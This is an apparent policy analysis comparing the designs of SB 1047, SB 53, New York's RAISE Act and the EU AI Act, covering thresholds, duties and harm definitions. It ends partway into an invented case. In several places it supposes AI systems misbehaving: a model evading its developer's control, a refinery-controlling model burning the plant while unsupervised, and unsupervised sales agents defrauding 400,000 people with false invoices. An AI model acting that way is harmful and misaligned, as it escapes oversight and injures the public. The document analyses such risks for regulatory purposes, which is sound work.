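# SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act: a comparison of their designs

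## The three laws, their versions and the EU rules beside them

SB 1047 and SB 53, from California, and the RAISE Act, from New York, are attempts to lower the risk that the most powerful AI models cause a catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, a large-scale cyberattack, or a system escaping its developer's control. Only SB 53 was in force in late 2026. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and it was rewritten so thoroughly that its two versions need separate treatment. All three texts concern the companies that train the largest models, not AI in general. The European Union regulates many of the same companies through its AI Act.

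### Models, weights, compute and fine-tuning

To build a modern AI model, a developer sets up a network of numbers, feeds it an enormous quantity of text, images or other data, and lets an automatic procedure adjust the numbers until the outputs become useful. Section 22757.11(f) of the Californian statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The EU's term is general-purpose AI model. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude easily meet the Californian definition, but a program that only reads mammograms does not.

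All four state texts define a model's weights in nearly the same words, as numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how inputs become outputs. For practical purposes, a finished model is a very large file of weights. Anyone who gets the file can run the model on suitable hardware, train away its refusals and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. Every text therefore lists unauthorised access to weights as a reportable incident, though under very different conditions.

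Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce a model's weights. The state laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. Section 22602(d) of SB 1047, officially the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines a computing cluster as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would reach the threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Compute appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a proxy for danger, as Newsom would later emphasize.

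Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data, which changes its weights. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on medical questions, and someone else might fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Because fine-tuning usually needs far less compute than the original training, drafters who use a compute threshold must decide whether the result counts as a new model and who is responsible for it. SB 1047 also has a broader term, "post-training modification" (section 22602(n)), which includes changes that can leave the weights as they are, such as giving a model access to tools or combining it with other software.

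### Four texts

| Text | Official name | Date | Status | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Passed 28–29 August 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | None |
| SB 53 | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Signed 29 September 2025 | In force (chapter 138 of 2025) | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act as passed (S6953-B/A6453-B) | Responsible AI Safety and Education Act | Passed June 2025, signed 19 December 2025 | Replaced by the amended text | 19 March 2026 under its original clause |
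| RAISE Act as amended (S8828) | Responsible AI Safety and Education Act | Signed 27 March 2026 | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both Californian bills. SB 1047 reached Newsom as an "enrolled" text, the final version approved by both houses. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a law based on the cost and size of models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting. But he accepted the bill's aim. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote, "Safety protocols must be adopted."

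Newsom then convened a group of academics and experts, who published their report in 2025, and Wiener returned with a narrower bill. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents SB 53 as a response to that report and quotes the report's leaders welcoming a move towards transparency and "trust but verify". Newsom signed the bill a year to the day after the veto. It kept the compute threshold he had criticised but dropped SB 1047's heavier requirements: the general duty of care, the shutdown capability and the annual audit by an outside firm.

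New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. The text was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted it changed, and complained in her approval memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). City & State (2025) described her counter-proposal as a complete rewrite. Legislators at first refused to weaken the bill that much, and they won some concessions before the two sides agreed on a text that largely followed SB 53.

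Hochul signed the June text anyway, on 19 December 2025. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order that Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) described as aiming to override state AI laws. Hochul made her condition explicit in her memorandum, reprinted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025): "On the basis of this agreement, I am pleased to sign this bill." In New York, this procedure is called a chapter amendment. The governor signs a bill as it stands, and the legislature passes the agreed corrections in its next session. The RAISE Act's amendment was introduced on 6 January 2026, passed the second chamber on 11 March and was signed on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

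Section 2 of the amendment, S8828 (the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), repeals the whole first version and replaces it with a new article 44-B of the General Business Law. The definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident now match SB 53 almost word for word. New York kept some features of its own, including an office with power to make rules and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

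Under section 3 of the first version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the law was to take effect on the ninetieth day after enactment. That day was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* lists the original law as in force from then. So for about a week, the stronger original version was in force, at least on paper. S8828 then moved the effective date to 1 January 2027 and set the repeal for the same day, so only the new article will bind anyone from that date.

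Readers of commentary from the winter of 2025–26 should check which version it describes. The December alert from Davis Wright Tremaine, for example, combines the June text's definition of harm with the negotiated text's fines, and lists an annual independent audit that neither text contains.

### Standards of conduct and duties to disclose

A legislature can address dangerous models by setting a standard of conduct. The company must act with a certain degree of care, and a court decides afterwards whether it did. Traffic law works this way when it forbids careless driving without listing every careless act.

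SB 1047 rested on a standard of reasonable care. Section 22603(a)(3)(A) refers to the developer's duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the bill's term for the disasters it was meant to prevent. The RAISE Act as passed had a similar but blunter rule. Under § 1421(2), a large developer could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under either rule, a judge would compare what the developer did with what a careful developer would have done on the same facts, and could find a breach even if the developer had fully followed its own safety plan.

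A disclosure duty requires a company to state truthfully what it does. Under nutrition labeling rules, for example, a manufacturer may sell very salty soup if the label states how much salt it contains. Section 22757.12(a) of SB 53 lists ten subjects on which a large frontier developer must publish its approach, including the thresholds it uses to decide that a model has become dangerous, the protections it then applies, and the security of its unreleased weights. The statute lets the company set the thresholds. In a dispute over publication, the court would look at whether the document exists, covers the ten subjects and makes true statements. These questions are easier to settle than whether somebody took enough care.

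Suppose a company's tests suggest that a new model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, and the company releases it behind a weak filter. Under SB 1047, the state's attorney general could have argued that the release was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the argument starts from the company's published framework. If the company promised a strong filter there, it is in breach, because SB 53 requires developers to follow what they publish. If it honestly promised very little, a claim under SB 53 is much harder to make, though other laws may apply.

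That gap is a drawback of the disclosure approach, and California's legislators seem to have known it. Section 1(p) of SB 53 states an intention to create more transparency, and adds that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". New York's legislators copied the sentence into S8828. The conduct approach also has a drawback, which is that a company cannot know beforehand exactly what will satisfy a court, especially in a field where good practice changes every few months. Hochul's complaint about specificity is a version of this worry.

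Each of the four texts uses more than one tool. The earlier texts, SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, would already have made developers publish a redacted copy of their safety plan. The later texts, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, rely mainly on publication and reporting, and they drop the free-standing rule against unreasonable risk.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is a much wider law, which also bans certain practices and regulates "high-risk" AI systems. Its obligations for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models,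 those that may pose "systemic risks", must also address dangers of large-scale harm. Like the American laws, the Commission gives weapons, cyber offence and loss of control as examples, but it adds harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. This part of the Act is closer to the conduct model, because it requires providers to address risks and not merely to describe their approach to them.

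The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with these obligations. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than a thousand stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its third and last chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of the most advanced models, as SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes. Any provider of a general-purpose model may sign. Under the terms in the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the Commission then concentrates on whether the signatory follows the Code, which should mean less paperwork and more predictability. Companies that don't sign must still meet all the Act's requirements. In mid-2025 Google and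 OpenAI agreed to sign and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act, as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported.

The Commission could not enforce the model rules for the first year, until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For models already on the market when the obligations began, enforcement starts in August 2027.

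The EU's "digital omnibus" on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before those powers began. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that it does not suspend or defer the obligations for general-purpose models. It did change the Code's formal status. The Commission could previously approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal instrument. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrites Article 56(6) to remove that power, so the Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its conclusion.

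The reason, according to Recital 41 of the same regulation, is that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. Companies can earn such a presumption by following certain official European standards, and an authority must then start from the assumption that they comply. Signing the Code has a weaker effect. To demonstrate compliance, signatories may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the Commission can still find that they have broken the Act.

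## Which models and companies are covered

All four state texts use a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, and each adds a test in dollars. That test is based on training cost in SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, and on company revenue in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could therefore have to write a safety plan under the first two texts but not under the other two.

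### SB 1047: compute plus training cost

Under section 22602(e) of the enrolled bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model is covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A model is also covered if it was made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

The developer calculates the cost from average market prices for cloud compute at the start of training, not from what it paid, so a company that owns its chips or has negotiated a discount gets roughly the same figure as one that rents at list price. From 2026, the dollar amounts would have risen each year with consumer prices in California.

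Under SB 1047, whoever does the original training, or a fine-tune above the second trigger, is the "developer" and has the bill's duties. Smaller changes create a "covered model derivative" (section 22602(f)), for which the original developer keeps some responsibility. The term also includes unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. This responsibility mattered most to companies that publish their weights, because outsiders could make the derivatives.

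The derivative clause counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the clause means that someone who removes a model's refusals for a few thousand dollars has made neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a drafting error, since section 22603(a)(3)(D) requires the developer's safety plan to describe how its tests assess the risks of post-training modifications, and sets no minimum cost for those modifications.

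SB 1047 would also have covered operators of large computing clusters, even if they trained no models themselves. For any customer using enough compute to train a covered model, section 22604 would have required the operator to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and keep records for seven years. SB 53 and both versions of the RAISE Act have no such rule for cloud providers.

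### The RAISE Act as passed: cost and distillation

The New York State Senate's June 2025 print of the RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds in its main definition of a frontier model: more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million (§ 1420(6)(a)). But § 1420(4) counts only the cost of the final training run, which leaves out failed runs and earlier experiments. To be a "large developer", a company must have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models (§ 1420(9)).

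This version of the RAISE Act has no rule on fine-tuning, but it does have one on knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model or its outputs to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Distillation can take far less compute than training from scratch, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss many distilled models. Under § 1420(6)(b), a model distilled from a frontier model is also a frontier model if its compute cost exceeds $5 million, regardless of how many operations its training took.

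The company test removes much of the distillation rule's effect. A newcomer that distils a rival's model for $6 million has made a frontier model, but it is not a large developer because it has not spent $100 million, and all the duties in § 1421 fall on large developers. The distillation rule would therefore have applied mostly to the smaller models of companies that were already covered because of their big ones.

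Under the original RAISE Act, if a developer transfers all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, the buyer becomes the large developer. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no equivalent clause, and they define a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Read literally, neither covers a company that buys a finished frontier model and trains nothing itself.

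### SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act: cumulative compute plus revenue

The later laws keep the 10^26 threshold but drop training cost as a criterion. Their definitions, in section 22757.11(i) of SB 53 and § 1420(9) of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, count both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score.

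SB 53's cumulative counting matters most for models that get much of their ability late in training. Suppose a developer uses 7×10^25 operations for the original run and then 4×10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1×10^26, which makes the result a frontier model under SB 53. Under SB 1047, the developer could have argued that neither stage passed 10^26 and that the fine-tuning trigger didn't apply because the starting model was not a covered model. A model can also cross SB 53's threshold after its release, so a developer just below it has to keep a running total.

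The definitions also changed in two other ways. First, the later laws apply only to foundation models, while the earlier texts apply to any sufficiently large AI model, including a specialised one for biology. This difference had little practical effect in mid-2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, looked for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 operations and found none that had been publicly disclosed. Second, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, not when the run ends.

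The revenue test then separates out large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write and follow a frontier AI framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, and only they can be fined.

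An earlier draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million. According to the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opposition included raising the threshold to $500 million and requiring a lighter report from companies below it. Section 1(k) of the statute (as published by GovBuddy) gives the aim as "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

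Revenue is a poor measure of whether a company is at the frontier. A laboratory with several billion dollars from investors and almost no sales could train one of the largest models in the world and still have only the light duties. The legislators seem to have seen this risk, since section 1(n) says that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed.

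The revenue test has practical advantages. The figure is in the company's accounts, the company knows in January which figure applies for the whole year, and nobody has to estimate the market price of compute. The affiliate rule closes a loophole by making a laboratory count the revenue of a large corporation that controls it, but not that of an investor without control. The drawback is delay, since a laboratory whose sales rise from zero to $2 billion during 2027 would have only light duties until January 2028.

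### What a cost test does as compute gets cheaper

An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4×10^14 useful operations per second in a large training run. At that rate, training a model with 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the training costs about $139 million, and the model meets both of SB 1047's tests for coverage.

If the rent falls to $1.44, the same training costs $100 million, and the bill no longer applies to it. Below that price, the number of operations that matters is however many $100 million will buy:

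| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations above which SB 1047 would apply |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $208 million | 1.00×10^26 |
| $2.00 | $139 million | 1.00×10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | 1.00×10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44×10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88×10^26 |

The inflation adjustment would have raised the break-even price slightly, to about $1.48 after a year of 3% inflation. The fine-tuning trigger is less sensitive to price. On the same assumptions, 3×10^25 operations cost about $42 million, and the price would have to fall to $0.48 before a fine-tune of that size cost less than $10 million.

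Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on further training of existing models, reports about 4.6×10^23 operations in some 88,000 hours on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or about 1.45×10^15 operations per second. That is more than three times the rate assumed above. At that speed, 10^26 operations take 19 million chip-hours, and the break-even price is about $5.20 per chip-hour. The paper's estimate depends on unusually high use of the chips' capacity, but at its more cautious alternative of 30% use, the break-even price is still about $2.40. Newer chips cost more to rent, but a model just over 10^26 could easily have dropped out of SB 1047's coverage within a few years of the bill's passage.

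Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose of the threshold. If the aim is to regulate only the few most expensive projects at any time, a threshold that rises as compute gets cheaper achieves this without new legislation. If the aim is to regulate models above a certain level of danger, it moves in the wrong direction. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* criticizes SB 53's fixed threshold of 10^26 operations on related grounds. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every 16 months, so developers need less and less compute for the same ability. At that rate, a model trained with 1.25×10^25 operations four years from now would match one trained with 10^26 today. The fixed threshold would miss the newer model, and a rising one would miss it by more.

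### Territory and exemptions

Both versions of the RAISE Act apply only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ..." (§ 1424 as passed, § 1425 as amended). This excludes very few models, because a Californian company that offers its chatbot to New Yorkers has deployed the model there. The Act does not cover a model that a company builds elsewhere and either keeps for itself or never offers in New York.

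*Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that SB 53 has no such clause, and SB 1047 didn't have one either. California's coverage therefore doesn't depend on where a company is headquartered, although the federal constitution limits how far a state can regulate conduct unconnected to it.

Unlike California, New York exempts universities. The RAISE Act as passed did not count accredited colleges and universities as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. The amended version narrows the exemption to accredited institutions "in New York State" doing research on AI models (§ 1426). A Massachusetts university whose model is used in New York therefore appears to have lost its exemption. The amended law also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York research institutions that share a state-backed computing centre.

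SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer (section 5(d)), and SB 1047 had a similar clause. SB 1047 also defined "person" as a list of private entities ending in "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that the definition excluded public bodies, perhaps including state universities. The definition in both versions of the RAISE Act ends the same way.

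### The EU's thresholds

The EU uses two compute thresholds and no cost or revenue test. In its guidance, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider of such a model has the EU AI Act's basic duties.

The second level is 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 51(2) of the AI Act creates a presumption that a general-purpose model trained with more total computation than this poses systemic risk, which brings the heavier duties. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, according to PPC Land. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold under the criteria in Annex XIII, as its guidelines on general-purpose models explain (European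 Commission, 2025). None of the American texts lets an official bring in an individual model in this way.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations is 30% of its main threshold of 10^26, so the two rules nearly coincide for a model trained with 10^26 operations. They diverge for larger models because SB 1047's threshold was fixed, while the European one rises with the compute used to train the original. The EU AI Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based.

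### Four invented developers

The four developers below all use the chip and the $2 price from the earlier example, and all make their models available in California, New York and the EU.

The large lab trains a general-purpose model with 4×10^26 operations, at a cost of about $556 million, and its corporate group had revenue of $5 billion last year. The start-up has raised $3 billion, has no revenue or corporate parent, and trains a model with 2×10^26 operations for $278 million. The fine-tuner is a software company with $800 million in revenue. It fine-tunes an open model that another company trained with 2×10^26 operations, using 5×10^23 more operations at a cost of about $700,000. The university is a private institution in New York State with gross revenue of $3 billion. It trains a model with 1.2×10^26 operations, using computing power that would cost $167 million at market prices, and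 shares the model with other academics for research only.

| Text | Large lab | Start-up | Fine-tuner | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Full duties | Full duties | No duties as developer | Full duties |
| RAISE Act as passed | Full duties | Full duties | None | Exempt |
| SB 53 | Full duties | Light duties | Probably none | Full duties |
| RAISE Act as amended | Full duties | Light duties | Probably none | Exempt |
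| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | None as a new provider | Exempt if solely for research |

The start-up's position changes most between the earlier and later American texts. It spends more than twice SB 1047's $100 million threshold, but under SB 53 it has to publish little more than a description of its product. In the EU, its lack of revenue doesn't affect whether it is covered.

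The "probably" for the fine-tuner comes from the wording of the cumulative rule. Its finished model took more than 10^26 operations to train if the original company's training is included. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the fine-tuner used only 5×10^23 operations. The more natural reading is that it is not a frontier developer. The opposite reading is arguable, because the same definition refers to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the original training run. Under that reading, the fine-tuner would have the full set of duties because its revenue is $800 million.

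These numbers are realistic for a fine-tuner. The larger project in *Thomson* used 4.6×10^23 operations, about one sixty-fifth of SB 1047's threshold. A fine-tuner that spent about $56 million to add 4×10^25 operations would have become a developer under SB 1047. It would still be below the EU's one-third threshold for this model and, on the natural reading, would have no duties under SB 53.

SB 53 puts this university in the top category because large universities take in a lot of money, which is an odd result for a revenue test that legislators adopted to protect small companies. The statute has no academic exemption and doesn't define "gross revenues", so the university could at most argue about what the term includes. Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but the university would lose that protection if it offered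 the model commercially.

### How many models and companies pass each threshold

Nobody knows exactly how many models are covered, because many developers no longer publish their training compute. Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 operations or more, from about a dozen developers. Only two had numerical estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6×10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a "speculative" 1.5×10^26. The list ends in mid-2025, so it gives a minimum for late 2026. It also leaves out 22 models that Epoch thought were probably below 10^25 but could not rule out.

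The best available figure for now is a projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in the conservative scenario and 80 in the aggressive one. Its median projection for 2030 is more than 200. It counts each large training run once, so several products built on one base model count as one. Epoch had already found at least 324 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP by May 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

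The number of companies is much smaller. Brookings estimates that SB 53 applies to about five to eight, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The range is plausible, but the same Brookings article says that no current model meets the 10^26 threshold, which it places several orders of magnitude above current training runs. That is wrong if Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, which Epoch rates as high-precision, is even roughly right.

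### Who can move the thresholds

Because the number of models is growing so fast, the power to change a threshold may matter as much as its starting value. SB 1047 would have given this power to California's Government Operations Agency. The agency would have had to issue binding regulations updating both compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models (section 11547.6 of the Government Code). If the agency had missed the deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

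Under SB 1047, the agency could change the compute threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 7.2×10^25 operations. If the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, the bill would still not have covered models trained with fewer than 7.2×10^25 operations, because they would have cost less than $100 million. That minimum would have risen as compute got cheaper.

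Changing SB 53's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer requires the legislature to pass a new statute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. An earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but the September 2025 amendments removed that power. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the three definitions (section 22757.14), with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's register entry for the department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* listed none as filed.

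The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Developers can estimate their training compute well in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. When Epoch tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that existing compute rules, including the EU's, rely on self-reported figures with no independent technical check. It warns that developers could stay under a threshold by distilling a model, or by splitting its training across reporting boundaries.

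The RAISE Act as passed had no procedure for updates and no inflation adjustment. Under the amended version, the new office in the Department of Financial Services publishes an annual report from 2028, which may recommend changes to the law (§ 1422(7)). The office can also make rules to implement the article (§ 1429), and Gluck contrasts this power with California's reliance on recommendations. The contrast is smaller for the thresholds, because § 1429 doesn't authorise the office to replace the statutory figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, though it could probably issue rules on how to count them.

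The European Commission can amend the EU's 10^25 threshold under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, through a delegated act that the European Parliament or the Council can block. The AI Act sets no formula or timetable for amendments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, the American figure, and review it periodically.

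## Which harms count

A developer's safety plan only has to cover the harms that the law defines. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed called these harms "critical harm". SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act instead use "catastrophic risk", which they define more broadly in some respects and more narrowly in others.

### The definitions side by side

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended |
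|---|---|---|---|
| Section | § 22602(g) | § 1420(7) | § 22757.11(c); § 1420(3) |
| People | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | No | No | Yes |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Same | Expert-level assistance in creating or releasing one |
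| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only as autonomous crime | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Autonomous crime | Any crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same | Murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Other | Grave harms of comparable severity | None | Model evading the control of its developer or user |

SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to choose a number. The weapons clause also had no alternative threshold in dollars, so a radiological device that made a business district unusable but hurt few people could have counted only under the last clause, as another grave harm "to public safety and security". None of the other state texts has a similar open-ended clause. The clause would have covered disasters the drafters hadn't imagined, but developers couldn't have known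 its limits in advance.

SB 53 shortened the list of crimes. Suppose a model that legitimately controls a refinery burns it down while unsupervised, killing no one. Arson requires intent, so the fire could count under both earlier texts. Arson isn't one of the four crimes in SB 53, so the state would have to argue that the model had evaded someone's control.

That last category is new in the later laws, and it doesn't depend on a crime. But a model's ability to escape matters only if it creates a risk of harm above the casualty or damage threshold, because the statute requires both a listed kind of conduct and harm on that scale. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the thresholds and the three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough.

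An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Assembly. The final text halved the number of people and kept the dollar figure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) calls SB 53's definition wider than the one in the RAISE Act as passed. It is wider on casualties and loss of control, but narrower in its single-incident rule and shorter list of crimes.

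### Likelihood and causation

The earlier texts define a harm and deal with its likelihood separately, in duties about "unreasonable" risk. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act include likelihood in the definition of a catastrophic risk, which must be "foreseeable and material", so a danger that nobody could reasonably have anticipated does not qualify.

"Material" is harder to interpret because the statutes don't specify whether it refers to probability alone. Compare a 1-in-100 chance of 60 deaths with a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths. The first is a hundred times more likely, but its expected number of deaths is 0.6, against 1 for the second. A company that looks only at probability might dismiss the worse risk. The EU's AI Act avoids this problem by defining risk, in Article 3(2), as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

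The texts also differ on how closely a harm must be connected to the model. Under SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed, the harm must be "caused or materially enabled" by the model or by the developer's handling of it. Under the later laws, the developer's activities need only "materially contribute" to the harm. None of the texts defines these phrases, but contribution is probably easier to show. If a group with a trained chemist and a working laboratory used a model to finish a nerve agent four months early, the model would have contributed to the attack, but the developer could argue that it didn't enable the attack because the group could have carried it out anyway. SB 53 partly narrows this broader standard by requiring "expert-level" assistance with weapons.

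The RAISE Act as passed had a further test for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". Such harm counted only if three conditions were met:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about.
- The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- Better design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

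This test would have applied to most of the weapons category, since a terrorist who releases a pathogen is an intervening human actor. The second condition looks very hard to meet. A developer can foresee that somebody will try to misuse a model with millions of users, but a successful attack with 100 casualties is rarely the probable result of releasing one. The version the New York State Senate passed in June 2025 was therefore weaker on weapons than its list of harms suggests. The amended Act drops the test, though § 1427(3) still lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible.

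### What the definitions leave out

SB 1047, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act all exclude harm from information that people could have found elsewhere, but they word the exclusion differently. SB 1047's exclusion applies if the information is "reasonably publicly accessible" to ordinary people without the help of a covered model or its derivatives. SB 53's applies if the information is public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model.

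If a model assembled a working protocol for making a toxin from steps scattered across forty specialist papers, SB 53's exclusion for publicly available information would not apply, because no public source has the information in a similar form. Under SB 1047, whose exclusion depended on whether an ordinary person could reasonably access the information, the developer could have argued that anyone can download the papers, and the state could have replied that an ordinary person wouldn't know which ones to download.

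The two exclusions also treat other AI models differently. SB 1047 rules out only covered models and their derivatives as alternative sources, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller open model that gives the same answer, and the exclusion would have grown as small models improved. SB 53 rules out all foundation models, so a developer can't excuse its model's output by showing that a rival's chatbot produces it too.

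The same three texts exclude some harms that a model causes in combination with other software. If an attacker uses a chatbot to write the menus of a program whose destructive part came from elsewhere, the chatbot's developer is not responsible for the damage. This exclusion adds little in SB 53, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

The later laws also exclude lawful activity by the federal government. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that lawful federal activity can still be deadly, citing the atomic tests in Nevada.

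A fall in share prices does not count as property damage under SB 53 (§ 22757.16) or the amended RAISE Act (§ 1423). Both laws need this rule because they define property to include intangible property, and shares are intangible. If a model damages a listed bank's records, and the bank spends $100 million on repairs and loses $5 billion in market value, only the $100 million counts. Without the rule, the fall in market value could make a moderate accident count as a catastrophe under the law. The RAISE Act as passed counted damages to "rights in money or property" and had no such rule, so one could argue that shareholders' losses counted.

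### Two invented cases

In the first case, a company rents out sales agents built on a frontier model. Nobody supervises the agents, and they begin sending false invoices. Over eleven months, 400,000 people pay an average of $3,000 each, for a total of $1.2 billion.

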